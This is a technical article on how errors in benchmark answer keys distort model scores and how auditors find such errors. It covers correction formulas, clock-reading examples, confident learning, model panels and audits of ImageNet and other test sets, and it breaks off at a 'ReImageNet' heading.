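If label errors are random and their rate ε is known, the true accuracy can be recovered from the measured accuracy. For a yes-or-no test, it is (measured accuracy − ε) / (1 − 2ε), which turns 89.6% back into 95% when ε is 6%. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) works out how many test items with unreliable labels are worth one perfectly labelled item under these assumptions, and finds that the number can be surprisingly low. If 6% of labels are wrong, getting an accuracy estimate with the same variance takes about 1.3 unreliably labelled items for each perfectly labelled one when the model's true accuracy is 70%, about 2.5 when it is 95%, and about 8.4 when it is 99%. Unreliable labels are therefore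 worth much less for testing today's strongest models.

Sometimes the answer key is less accurate than the model. In *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, Lehner (2015) considers a system that is 90% accurate and experts who are 60% accurate. If each item has four possible answers, the system would agree with an expert on only about 55% of items. Lehner estimates the experts' accuracy from how often they agree with each other, then uses that to estimate the system's accuracy. In simulations, the estimates were close to the true values even when the experts were much less accurate than the system.

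All of these corrections assume that errors are independent. When the model's errors and the annotator's were related, Lam and Stork could give only an upper and a lower bound on the true error rate, and Cormack and Kołcz call those bounds wide. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) extends the correction to other measures and to several annotators, but assumes that the annotators' error rates are known. Su lists only four earlier works on testing with unreliable labels, one of which found that methods that assume annotators err independently become less reliable as the annotators' errors become more alike.

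### Why a larger test doesn't help

A score from 1,000 items would differ slightly on another 1,000 by chance. More items reduce this sampling error, but they don't change ε, b or c, so the distortion stays the same. The table shows the careful model and the imitator again, with the usual 95% margin of error around each measured score.

| Test items | Careful model (true accuracy 94.1%) | Imitator (true accuracy 90.5%) |
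|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89.6% ± 1.9 | 92.9% ± 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 89.6% ± 0.6 | 92.9% ± 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 89.6% ± 0.2 | 92.9% ± 0.2 |

With 1,000 items, the two ranges just overlap, and a cautious reader might call the result a tie, but with 100,000 items the wrong model seems to be the clear winner.

eBay's *A Surprising Pitfall of Human Judgement and How to Correct It* has a similar example, in which people judge whether each picture in a collection shows a pet. The true share of pets is 70%, but the average estimate over many simulations is 64% because the judges make mistakes. The usual margin of error is then centred on the wrong number. The two-answer formula gives 64% if judges are wrong on 15% of the pictures.

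*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that random errors in category labels produce a bias, rather than cancelling out as they do in some other kinds of measurement. If people read a thermometer a little too high as often as a little too low, the average of many readings is close to the true temperature. One wrong label can't make up for another in this way, because a model with high accuracy loses a point on nearly all of them.

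### When the key is one minute off

When numerical readings are scored with a tolerance, an error in the answer key shifts the range of accepted answers. Suppose a clock shows 10:31, the key says 10:32 and the tolerance is one minute. The scoring program accepts 10:31, 10:32 and 10:33. A model that answers 10:31 still gets the point, but one that answers 10:30 loses it despite being only a minute off, and one that answers 10:33 gets it despite being two minutes off.

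The total effect depends on how large the model's own errors are. Suppose a model reads 60% of clocks exactly, 15% one minute early, 15% one minute late, 5% two minutes early and 5% two minutes late. The table shows how many of its answers the program accepts.

| Error in the key | One-minute tolerance | Two-minute tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% |
| 1 minute | 80% | 95% |
| 2 minutes | 20% | 80% |
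| 3 minutes | 5% | 20% |

A perfect reader loses no points if the key's error is within the tolerance. A model that is often a minute off loses points even when the key's error is small. The distortion formula still works if b and c both count answers within the tolerance. When the key is one minute off and the tolerance is one minute, b is 90% and c is still 80%, because an exact reading is within a minute of both the true time and the key. If a tenth of the labels were a minute off, the model's score would be one point too low.

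A wider tolerance keeps more of the annotators' errors from affecting the score, but it also hides real differences between models. In this example, the model reads only 60% of the correctly labelled clocks exactly, but the two-minute tolerance gives it a perfect score on them.

Rounding is worse because a model can learn to round too. If an annotator rounds every reading to the nearest five minutes and the tolerance is one minute, a perfect reader is marked wrong on every clock whose minute ends in 2, 3, 7 or 8, and scores about 60%, ignoring complications near the hour. A model that rounds like the annotator scores 100%, although only 60% of its answers are within a minute of the true time. If the annotator rounded only one reading in ten, the perfect reader would score about 96% and the rounding model about 64%.

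### Human baselines and shared misreadings

The same formula also applies to human baselines. Test takers tend to misread the same images as the annotators, which raises c for them.

In the earlier example of shared errors, 5% of images led 80% of readers to the same wrong answer, and each reader was right on 90% of all images. Suppose a large crowd wrote the answer key by majority vote, so the key is wrong on that 5% and right on everything else. A person who takes the test repeats the crowd's mistake on 80% of the misleading images, while a model that isn't misled reads them all correctly. Suppose also that the model makes more mistakes than the person on the other images, so both have a true accuracy of 90%.

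| | True accuracy | Score against the crowd's key |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 90% | 93% |
| Model that isn't misled | 90% | 85% |

The person seems to be 8 points better than the model. A baseline taken from the majority answer of a second large crowd would score 100% because both crowds misread the same images in the same way, but its true accuracy would be 95%.

Annotators can make the same errors, as Cormack and Kołcz's data show for email rather than images. For each of 80,476 messages, Cormack and Kołcz had two volunteers' judgments of whether it was spam, as well as a more careful reference label. Each set of judgments differed from the reference labels on just under 7% of messages. If the errors had been independent, both volunteers would have been wrong on about 379 messages. Both were wrong on 1,467, nearly four times as many, though the reference labels may be wrong in some of these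 cases.

If the second set of judgments is used as the answer key, the first set scores 89.9%, below its true accuracy of 93.1%. The score is too low even though the volunteers shared some errors, because the first volunteer was right on most of the messages that the second got wrong. A program that was also 93.1% accurate but made its errors independently would score only 87.2%, so the shared errors gave people a 2.7-point advantage over an equally accurate program.

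How often people agree also limits how accurate they can be. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) assumes that when one annotator is right about an item, another is at least as likely as usual to be right too. Two people who are each right a fraction *a* of the time are then both right at least *a*² of the time, and they agree whenever both are right. Their accuracy is therefore at most the square root of their agreement rate, so two equally accurate people who agree on 81% of images are at most 90% accurate. The email volunteers agreed on 89.9% of messages, which gives a limit of 94.8%, and their true accuracy was slightly lower.

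*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), about tests of language understanding, recommends that researchers publish each person's answers as well as the overall human score. It also recommends reporting how many people answered each item, what training and guidelines they had, and whether the score is an average or a majority vote. Other researchers can use the individual answers to recalculate the human score if they find errors in the answer key.

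An answer key avoids shared misreadings if the answers are set when the images are made. A program that draws a clock with its hands at 10:57 can record 10:57 as the answer without anyone reading the dial. A person who reads 11:57 is then marked wrong, even if many other people would make the same mistake. Safar drew ClockBench's clocks for the test, so its key doesn't have to depend on anyone's reading. In the example above, the person and the model would both score 90% against such a key.

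Taking labels from what pictures were meant to show works only if whoever builds the test controls what the pictures actually show. The labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, come from the digits writers were asked to copy, as Northcutt and colleagues explain. A writer who copied the wrong digit or wrote it illegibly created a label error that no annotator made. Quick, Draw!, a collection of doodles, takes its labels from what players were asked to draw, and many players didn't finish or drew something else. An image generator asked for a clock at 10:57 may also draw a different time, so someone still has to check what the clock shows.

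### Models trained on the same mistakes

Models often learn from training images that were labelled in the same way as the test images, and this can raise c. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) showed how this happens in *Distributional Generalization*, using the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10. They labelled each photograph "animal" or "object", but changed the label of 30% of the cats to "object". They then trained a network until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. On new photographs, it classified roughly 30% of the cats as objects but made few such mistakes with other animals. The network had learned the pattern of wrong labels for cats, even though no label identified which animals were cats.

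The same thing could happen with any kind of image that a network can tell apart from others, such as 1s with a long upstroke. Suppose annotators label a share p of these 1s as 7s in both the training and the test images, and the network learns to call the same share 7s, whether or not the test label is wrong. The network and the label are then both wrong on a share p² of these test images and both right on a share (1 − p)², so its measured accuracy on them is p² + (1 − p)², while its true accuracy is 1 − p. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) uses similar reasoning to predict the test scores of networks trained on wrong labels, assuming that their predictions are distributed like the labels.

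| Share of these images that annotators mislabel (p) | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 90% |
| 30% | 58% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 68% | 20% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

When p is below 50%, learning from the annotators' mistakes lowers both the network's measured accuracy and its true accuracy, and the measured accuracy is still the lower of the two. When p is above 50%, the measured accuracy is too high. Taking a majority vote among more annotators increases this overestimate for images that mislead most people, because it pushes p towards 100% in both the training and the test labels.

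Nakkiran and Bansal's finding applies mainly to networks that fit their training labels perfectly. A network that learned only the most common label for each kind of image would never reproduce the wrong labels when p is below 50% and would always reproduce them when p is above 50%.

Northcutt and colleagues suggest two reasons why large ImageNet models repeat more of the wrong labels than small ones. Large models may learn more of the patterns in the training labels, including the annotators' systematic mistakes. Researchers have also spent years choosing designs that score well on the original test labels, which favors designs that reproduce those mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues didn't test which reason matters more.

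Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, found that the more a model depends on ImageNet's training data, the less it gains from corrected test labels. In the later audit of the full validation set, Volkov and colleagues found that correcting the labels added 5.1 points to the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but only 0.05 to that of EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 46.1% of the wrongly labeled images that show one object from ImageNet's list of classes, and EVA-02 correctly classified 35.6%. Some of GPT-5.4's gain came from images with several valid labels, so annotators' mistakes do not account for all 5.1 points.

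## How label errors are found

In Northcutt and colleagues' audit of ten test sets, expert reviewers spent an average of 67 seconds on each ImageNet label. At that pace, one person would need about 930 hours to check all 50,000 validation images. Auditors therefore usually check a random sample, or have a program flag suspicious labels and check only those.

Precision and recall measure how well a flagging method works. Precision is the share of flagged items whose labels are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong labels that the method flags. Precision is easy to measure because auditors look at the flagged items anyway. To measure recall, they also have to search for errors among the items the method did not flag.

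### Blind second readings

The most direct method is to draw items at random, have someone read each image without seeing its label, and compare their answer with the label. When the two differ, a third person checks the image and decides which is right. The share of wrong labels in the sample estimates the error rate of the whole benchmark, which no flagging method provides on its own.

The second reader shouldn't see the label because people tend to accept a suggested answer. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured this effect by asking people to name objects in photographs, with and without a suggested answer. The suggestion raised the share of people who chose that answer by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects and 4.5 for animals, but had no such effect for KITTI, a collection of street scenes.

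A blind reading of a clock is more useful if it records where each hand points as well as the time. Cazzaniga's AI readers gave the shorter hand's position in hours, to one decimal place, and the longer hand's in minutes. They also noted whether they could tell the hands apart. A script then sorted the dials into categories, including one for swapped hands.

A disagreement doesn't prove that the label is wrong. If 2% of the labels are wrong and a second annotator gets 3% of the images wrong, most of the disagreements are the second annotator's mistakes. For *ENIGMA-360* (2026), a collection of videos of industrial work, six people judged 318 frames again without seeing the labels, which recorded whether a hand was taking hold of an object or letting go. They agreed with 88.68% of the labels, and some of the 36 frames they disagreed on were ambiguous or mostly hidden from view.

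Small samples give rough estimates. If 14 of 500 sampled labels are wrong, the estimate is 2.8%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 1.7% and 4.6%. Penquitt and colleagues had at least 11 people name each object in Pascal VOC, a standard photo collection, and then checked samples of the original and new names. They found 1.4% ± 1.3 of the original names wrong and 3.0% ± 2.2 of the new ones, so the samples were too small to show which set had fewer errors.

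### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method that needs only the recorded labels and a model's predicted probabilities for each image. It works as follows:

1. Split the images into four parts. Train a model on three of them, have it predict the fourth, and repeat until every image has a prediction from a model that never trained on it. Otherwise the model might just have memorized the label.
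2. For each category, average the predicted probability of that category over all the images with that label. This average is the category's threshold.
3. Assign each image to a category if its probability for that category reaches the threshold. If several categories qualify, choose the most probable. If none does, leave the image out.
4. Count the images in a table of recorded labels against likely true labels. Flag every image for which the two differ.

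In this invented example, four images are labeled 1 and four are labeled 7. The threshold for 1 is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.10, which is 0.70. The threshold for 7 is 0.65.

| Image | Recorded label | Probability of 1 | Probability of 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Likely a 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Likely a 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Likely a 1 |
| D | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Likely a 7, flagged |
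| E | 7 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Likely a 7 |
| F | 7 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Likely a 7 |
| G | 7 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Left out |
| H | 7 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Likely a 1, flagged |

A simpler method would flag every image whose label differs from the model's first choice, including G. Confident learning does not flag G because 0.55 is below the threshold for a 1. Separate thresholds also help when a model is overconfident about one category, because that category's threshold rises too.

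With 1,000 images for each label, the table in step 4 might look like this:

| Recorded label | Likely a 1 | Likely a 7 | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 931 | 19 | 50 |
| 7 | 72 | 828 | 100 |

The method flags 19 + 72 = 91 images. To estimate the total number of errors, it scales each row up to 1,000 to account for the images left out. The 19 becomes 20 and the 72 becomes 80, so about 100 of the 2,000 labels (5%) are probably wrong. Auditors can review the 91 flagged images. Alternatively, they can do as Northcutt and colleagues did, ranking all the images by how far the probability of the recorded label falls below that of the most probable other label, and review the top 100.

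The model's probabilities don't have to be exact. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang give the example of a dog labeled "fox", with thresholds of 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for foxes. If the ideal probabilities are 0.9 for dog and 0.2 for fox, the method still flags the image when the model's probability for dog is up to 0.1 too low and its probability for fox is almost 0.4 too high.

The method assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true category. This is reasonable for leopards, which people are more likely to label as jaguars than as bathtubs. It fails when the mistake depends on the individual image, such as a 1 with a long upstroke. Suppose annotators label 80% of these 1s as 7s. A model trained on their labels learns to classify them as 7s, so the method accepts the wrong labels and may flag the correct 20% as errors.

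Confident learning also needs a fixed list of categories with enough images in each. A clock read to the minute has 720 possible readings, so the 1,911 COCO clock photographs that Yang and colleagues labelled average fewer than three per reading, too few for a meaningful threshold.

### How often confident learning is right

Northcutt and colleagues showed each flagged item to five paid workers. The share of flags the workers confirmed averaged 51% across the ten test sets and ranged from 15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 90% for a collection of sound clips.

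"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" counts a flagged label as an error if fewer than three of five workers chose it alone, which is a loose definition. On ImageNet, 2,916 of the 5,440 flagged labels (54%) met it. For 597 of these, most workers thought both the recorded label and the model's suggestion were right, so the label was incomplete. For another 598, no answer had a majority. Most workers rejected the remaining 1,721 labels, which are 32% of those flagged.

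To find out what the method had missed, experts also reviewed 1,000 ImageNet images it had not flagged and 934 it had flagged. They could see the recorded label and the model's best alternative, so their review was not blind.

| Experts' verdict | Flagged images | Images not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The model's alternative is right | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Neither label is right | 10.6% | 3.7% |
| Both labels are right | 13.1% | 9.1% |
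| Total with a problem | 41.4% | 16.0% |

Confident learning had flagged only 11% of the images. Those images were 2.6 times as likely as the rest to have a problem, but most of the problems were still among the unflagged images. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that about 20% of ImageNet's labels had a problem, compared with the 6% they had found by checking flagged images. Not counting images where both the original and the suggested label were right, the experts' figures imply that about 9% of all labels were wrong and that the method had flagged a third of them.

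Other tests have been less favourable. For *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) had medically knowledgeable crowd workers check 16,577 photographs of skin diseases for clearly wrong diagnoses. About 32% of the labels were wrong. The researchers measured how often each method ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one. Confident learning scored 48.1%, no better than chance, and the best method, SelfClean, scored 58.3%. Many skin diseases look alike, and the workers also found these errors hard to judge. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), the labels that confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10, where the photographs are much easier, did not match the errors that people recognized.

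Researchers often test methods for flagging label errors by adding artificial errors to a clean dataset. Penquitt and colleagues instead tested several methods on real errors, most of them objects that the original annotators had overlooked. Each method compared the original annotations with the predictions of a detector, a model that finds and names objects. The table shows the results for COCO.

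| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything the detector reports that is not in the key | 2.1% | 98.3% |
| Check only the reports the detector is most confident about | 37.9% | 51.1% |
| ObjectLab | 34.5% | 27.9% |
| MetaDetect | 29.5% | 32.8% |
| Loss inspection | 13.9% | 31.1% |

The last three are published methods that did worse than sorting by the detector's confidence, here and on the three other collections. Sorting by confidence worked best on KITTI, with 56.6% precision and 62.3% recall. For every method except the first, Penquitt and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best balance of precision and recall, which requires knowing where the errors are. An auditor who had to guess the cut-off would probably do worse.

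### Panels of models

A panel of strong models flags an item when several of them give the same answer and it differs from the benchmark's label. The models don't have to be trained on those labels, and the ones that aren't are less likely to have learned the annotators' habits.

In Mohammad and Younis's audit of POPE, the panel flagged a question when at least 27 of its 30 models disagreed with the answer key. The panel also covered ten other groups of yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs, and it flagged 837 questions across all the groups. The AI auditor judged that 722 of these (86%) had a wrong label and that 107 were unclear. A person then checked a sample from outside POPE and confirmed 24 of the 27 supposed errors on which they could reach a decision. If that rate holds for all 722, about three quarters of the panel's flags were right.

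Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a label error on a yes-or-no question, because all models that contradict the answer key must give the same answer. If 27 models read a clock as 10:31 and the key gives 6:51, their agreement is stronger evidence, because models misreading the clock could have given hundreds of other times.

Volkov and colleagues estimated label errors in test sets derived from ImageNet using GPT-5.4 and the image-recognition model SigLIP2-g, which they chose because the two tend to make different mistakes. On one of these sets, ImageNet-V2, which has 10,000 newly collected images, the models gave the same answer for 6,801 images. That answer contradicted the label on 11.15% of those images.

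Some of those contradictions are model errors. To estimate how many, Volkov and colleagues looked at images from their own re-annotated version of ImageNet on which the two models agreed. The shared answer was wrong on 4.74% of them. Subtracting this from 11.15% leaves an estimated label error rate of 6.41%, or about 436 of the 6,801 images. They call this a lower bound because it excludes label errors among the 3,199 images on which the models disagreed.

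The subtraction is valid only if the models make shared mistakes equally often on both sets of images. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, another test set in the study, because its builders chose photographs that an earlier model had misclassified. If the models share more mistakes on difficult images, the estimate is too high and may not be a lower bound.

A single strong model also wrongly flags many correct labels. Volkov and colleagues describe an earlier test in which trained annotators saw GPT-4o's answers for difficult images where the model had disagreed with them. The annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases. Some of the answers they accepted may have been wrong, since Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that a model's predictions can influence annotators.

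### Consistency checks

Some errors show up as contradictions within the answer or the image, which a program can check for without a trained model. For example, the lines on a receipt should add up to the total, and the hour hand of a clock should be consistent with the minute hand.

Someone first records where a clock's two hands point, as Cazzaniga's readers did. A program can then check whether the hour hand's position matches the recorded time. Yang and colleagues used this check to explain one of their model's mistakes, but not to audit their labels, so they give no precision or recall for it.

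The check can't detect labels that are wrong but geometrically possible, such as a time misread from a mirrored dial. It also assumes that the hour hand is in the right place, which is often untrue of drawings. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI system that read scanned forms from the Mini-Cog, a dementia screening test in which patients draw a clock. In 40 of the system's 130 errors on the clock pages, the two hands were too similar in length to tell apart. If they point at the 12 and the 4, the time could be 12:20 or 4:00. On a real clock, the hour hand at 12:20 would be 10 degrees past the 12, but a patient may not draw it that precisely.

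Rules for checking annotations can be very precise. *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (2026) describes a rule-based program that reads only the annotation files of OSDaR23, a collection of camera and sensor recordings from railways. For six types of error, everything the program flagged was a real error. It found 35,931 errors in 1.65 million annotation elements, although people had already inspected the collection by hand. Its recall is unknown, because it finds only the kinds of error that someone has written a rule for.

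Video allows another check, because the time on a working clock advances at a constant rate. Yang and colleagues used this to label 3,443 time-lapse videos for training, without anyone reading a dial. Their program worked as follows:

1. A model read the clock in every frame.
2. The program picked two frames at random, drew a straight line through their readings and counted the frames within three minutes of the line. It did this many times and kept the line that fitted the most frames. The line wrapped round from 11:59 to 12:00.
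3. It accepted the video if the line fitted at least 70% of the frames, and used the line to correct the rest.
4. It rejected videos in which the clock moved less than 10 minutes, since there was too little movement to test the readings.

The first round accepted 1,670 videos. Yang and colleagues retrained the model on them and repeated the process, and the fifth round accepted 2,511. The model's accuracy on clocks in COCO rose from 59.6% to 82.9%, so most of the labels must have been good. The researchers describe false acceptances as uncommon but don't count them. One accepted video showed a clock that stood still at the beginning and end. The program also rejected a clock that ran perfectly, because it didn't find the right line in the number of tries allowed.

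The constant-rate check is good at catching swapped hands. If an annotator swaps the hands throughout a video, the labeled time jumps by an hour every five minutes, which doesn't fit a straight line. But the check can't detect an error that is the same in every frame. If the dial is turned by 30 degrees, every reading is 65 minutes off and the readings still advance at the right speed.

### Outside records and built-in answers

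Auditors can also compare labels with records that don't depend on anyone reading the image, such as the running time of *The Clock*, which Yang and colleagues used to label their film images. These records normally give the actual time, but a label should give the time shown on the dial, so the two will differ for a stopped clock even if the annotator read it correctly. The records can also be wrong, and Yang and colleagues suggest using clocks in photographs to correct the times stored by cameras.

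A record of an event doesn't define what its label should mean. The annotators of *ENIGMA-360* had headset logs to help them mark when each action happened, but about 10% of the start and end times were still inconsistent. Most of these cases arose because it was unclear when an action ended, for example when a hand moved away slowly after tightening a screw.

A program that draws a clock and records its time can still produce a wrong label if it has a bug. The image can also be ambiguous even when the label is correct. Yang and colleagues' generator adds blur, shadows and stray lines to make its clocks realistic, and too much of this could make a clock impossible to read.

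AI image generators are much less reliable than drawing programs. Cazzaniga asked 20 current generators for pictures of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Only 43% of the dials showed the requested time, even allowing the minute hand to be off by five minutes, so a benchmark that used the requested times as its answer key would have been wrong on 57% of the clocks. A quarter of the dials showed 10:10, the usual time in watch advertisements. Attaching a drawing of the correct dials raised the share of images with all three clocks right from 34% to 75%.

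### Estimating the total from flagged items

An audit that checks only flagged items gives a lower bound on the number of errors, because it counts every unflagged label as correct. For example, if a program flags 400 of a test's 10,000 items and reviewers confirm that 204 of those (51%) are mislabeled, the audit has found errors in 2.0% of the test. Any errors among the other 9,600 labels are not counted.

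To estimate how many errors the program missed, reviewers check a random sample of the items it didn't flag. If 0.8% of the sample is mislabeled, the 9,600 unflagged items probably contain about 77 more errors. Adding the 204 already found gives a total of about 281, or 2.8% of all items, so the program's recall is 204 out of 281, or about 73%.

The margin of error depends on the size of that sample. With 8 errors in 1,000 unflagged items, the plausible range for the whole test's error rate is about 2.4% to 3.5%. If reviewers had instead drawn all 1,400 items they checked at random and found the same overall rate, the range would have been 2.0% to 3.8%. Flagging therefore makes the estimate more precise, as long as reviewers also sample the items that the program passed.

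Mohammad and Younis combined the panel's flags with a random sample. For most of the groups other than POPE, the random sample had 126 questions that the auditor could decide, and one of these had a wrong label. In one group of 800 COCO questions, the panel flagged eight and the auditor found six of them wrong. Applying the rate of 1 in 126 to the other 792 questions adds about six more errors, for an estimate of 1.5%. Half of that estimate depends on the single wrong label in the random sample, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.9% to 5%.

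### Errors that no method flags

Confident learning and panels flag a label only when a model disagrees with it. If a model makes the same mistake as the annotator, its answer matches the key, so these methods miss the error and the model's score rises.

In the earlier example of the imitator, a test of 1,000 items has 60 wrong labels. The model reads 12 of those images correctly, gives a different wrong answer on 12 and repeats the wrong label on 36. An auditor who checked every item where the model disagreed with the key would find 24 of the wrong labels and miss the 36 that gave the model undeserved points.

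Adding more models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both marked wrong, they had chosen the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for which company had made them.

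These questions had no images, and some of the agreement may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, they are marked as making the same mistake. Models can also share mistakes on images. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows six examples in which three separately trained vision-language models confidently gave the same wrong answer. The paper selected these examples from cases where all three models were wrong, so they don't show how common this is.

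Blind second readings have a similar weakness, because two people can misread an image in the same way. Expert reviewers, sharper images and more time help, but they can't recover information missing from the image. If someone flips a photograph of a clock without numerals, annotators, second readers and models would probably all agree on the mirrored time. Yang and colleagues' program wouldn't catch a flipped time-lapse video either, because it accepts a clock that runs backwards at a constant rate. Only an outside record, such as the original photograph, would show that the label was wrong.

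## What audits of object-recognition test sets have found

Since 2020, at least five research groups have re-examined all or part of ImageNet's validation set and published very different error rates. Much of the difference comes from what each group counted as an error. Re-annotations of COCO have also produced differing results, with one raising the scores of every model tested and another lowering them.

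### Ten test sets

The 2021 audit by Northcutt and colleagues covered six image datasets, three text datasets and one audio dataset. The team used confident learning to flag items that might be mislabeled. Five paid workers then compared each flagged item with typical examples of the recorded category and of the category the model predicted. An item counted as a label error unless at least three workers chose only the recorded label.

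Two collections had too many flagged items to check them all, so workers checked a random sample. They confirmed label errors in 1,870 of 2,500 flagged drawings from Quick, Draw!, which implies about 5.1 million errors among the 6.8 million drawings flagged.

| Test set | Contents | Items | Flagged | Errors | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
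| CIFAR-10 | Tiny photographs, 10 categories | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny photographs, 100 categories | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs of objects | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs of objects | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| Quick, Draw! | Doodles | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | About 5.1 million | 10.12% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Text | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
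| IMDB | Film reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 10.0 million | 533,249 | About 390,000 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 20,371 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The ten error rates average 3.3%. Each is a minimum, because the workers checked only flagged items. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same kind of tiny photograph, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many categories and eleven times as many errors.

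Correcting ImageNet's labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models. Northcutt and colleagues then increased the share of mislabelled images by removing correctly labelled ones at random, and scored the models against the corrected labels. They report that the 18-layer ResNet-18 overtook the 50-layer ResNet-50 when the share rose from 2.9% to 9%. On CIFAR-10, the 11-layer VGG-11 overtook the 19-layer VGG-19 when the share rose by about 5 percentage points.

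The 9% figure looks too low. ResNet-18 was 8.7 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on the mislabelled images but is about six points less accurate on ImageNet as a whole, so it should catch up only when roughly 40% of the images are mislabelled. The CIFAR-10 result is based on only the 18 images for which most workers agreed on a different label.

### The 2020 re-reading of ImageNet

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had already built a new answer key for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They wanted people to compare several possible labels, because ImageNet's original workers had seen only one at a time. Their procedure had four steps:

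1. Nineteen recognition models proposed labels, an average of 13 per image. Five experts labelled 256 images by hand, and the researchers used these to choose six of the models. The six proposed only 7.4 labels per image but still covered 97.1% of the experts' labels.
2. If all the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it. This settled 25,111 images without anyone looking at them.
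3. For each of the other 24,889 images, five paid workers saw up to eight proposed labels at a time and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to each.
4. Dawid and Skene's method, which gives reliable annotators more weight, combined the answers. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth worker's answer, because many of ImageNet's animal photographs came from expert websites.

The new key, called ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. No label survived for the other 3,163, and Beyer and colleagues left them out. A model's answer is scored as correct if it matches any of the accepted labels for the image.

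The original ImageNet labels scored 90.02% on this measure. Two models of the time scored slightly higher, BiT-L with 90.54% and Noisy Student with 90.55%. BiT-L had an advantage because it was one of the six models that proposed labels, but Noisy Student was not one of them. The second step is the method's weak point, because any mistake the models shared with the original annotators was carried into the new labels.

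The new labels also showed that models had learned the annotators' habits. More than three quarters of the photographs labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. A model that named one of the visible objects at random would match the original label about 30% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time, so it had learned which of the objects ImageNet tends to use as the label. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

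### Ferrets, kayaks and duplicates

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, compared the labels from four earlier audits, including those of Beyer and colleagues, Tsipras and colleagues and Northcutt and colleagues. More than one audit had reviewed 57.2% of the validation images. For only about 58% of those images, or 33% of the validation set, every audit that had reviewed the image agreed on its labels. Where they agreed, the original label was right nearly 94% of the time.

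Kisel and colleagues then hired an expert to re-label four categories from the weasel family, with 50 validation images each.

| Category | Original label correct | What the other images showed |
|---|---|---|
| Mink | 68% | Mostly animals that the expert could not identify for certain (30%) |
| Weasel | 44% | Polecats (16%), domestic ferrets (10%), minks, otters, badgers and others |
| Polecat | 32% | Mostly domestic ferrets (40%) |
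| Black-footed ferret | 2% | Mostly domestic ferrets (80%) |

Only one of the 50 ImageNet images labeled "black-footed ferret" shows one, a wild American species. The category's full name also includes the word "ferret" by itself, which usually means the pet. Every worker therefore had the same good reason to approve a pet ferret, so a majority vote could not have removed the error. Domestic ferrets have no category, so most of these images have no correct label. The four categories have unusually many label errors, so they are weak evidence about ImageNet as a whole.

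Sometimes it is unclear whether the label or the category name is wrong. All the validation images labelled "canoe" show kayaks, and ImageNet has no kayak category. OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to category names, classified 48% of them correctly when the name was "canoe" and 100% when Kisel and colleagues changed it to "kayak". A model trained on ImageNet photographs is less affected, because the training images labelled "canoe" include many kayaks.

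The audit also found 797 validation images with exact copies in the training set, always under a different label, and 29 pairs of identical validation images with different labels. Together these make up at most 855 images, or 1.7% of the validation set. Removing them raised OpenCLIP's score from 84.61% to 85.32%, and that of EfficientNetV2, which learned from ImageNet's training labels, from 85.56% to 86.57%. EfficientNetV2 may have gained more because it had learned a different label for many of these images during training.

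### ReImageNet

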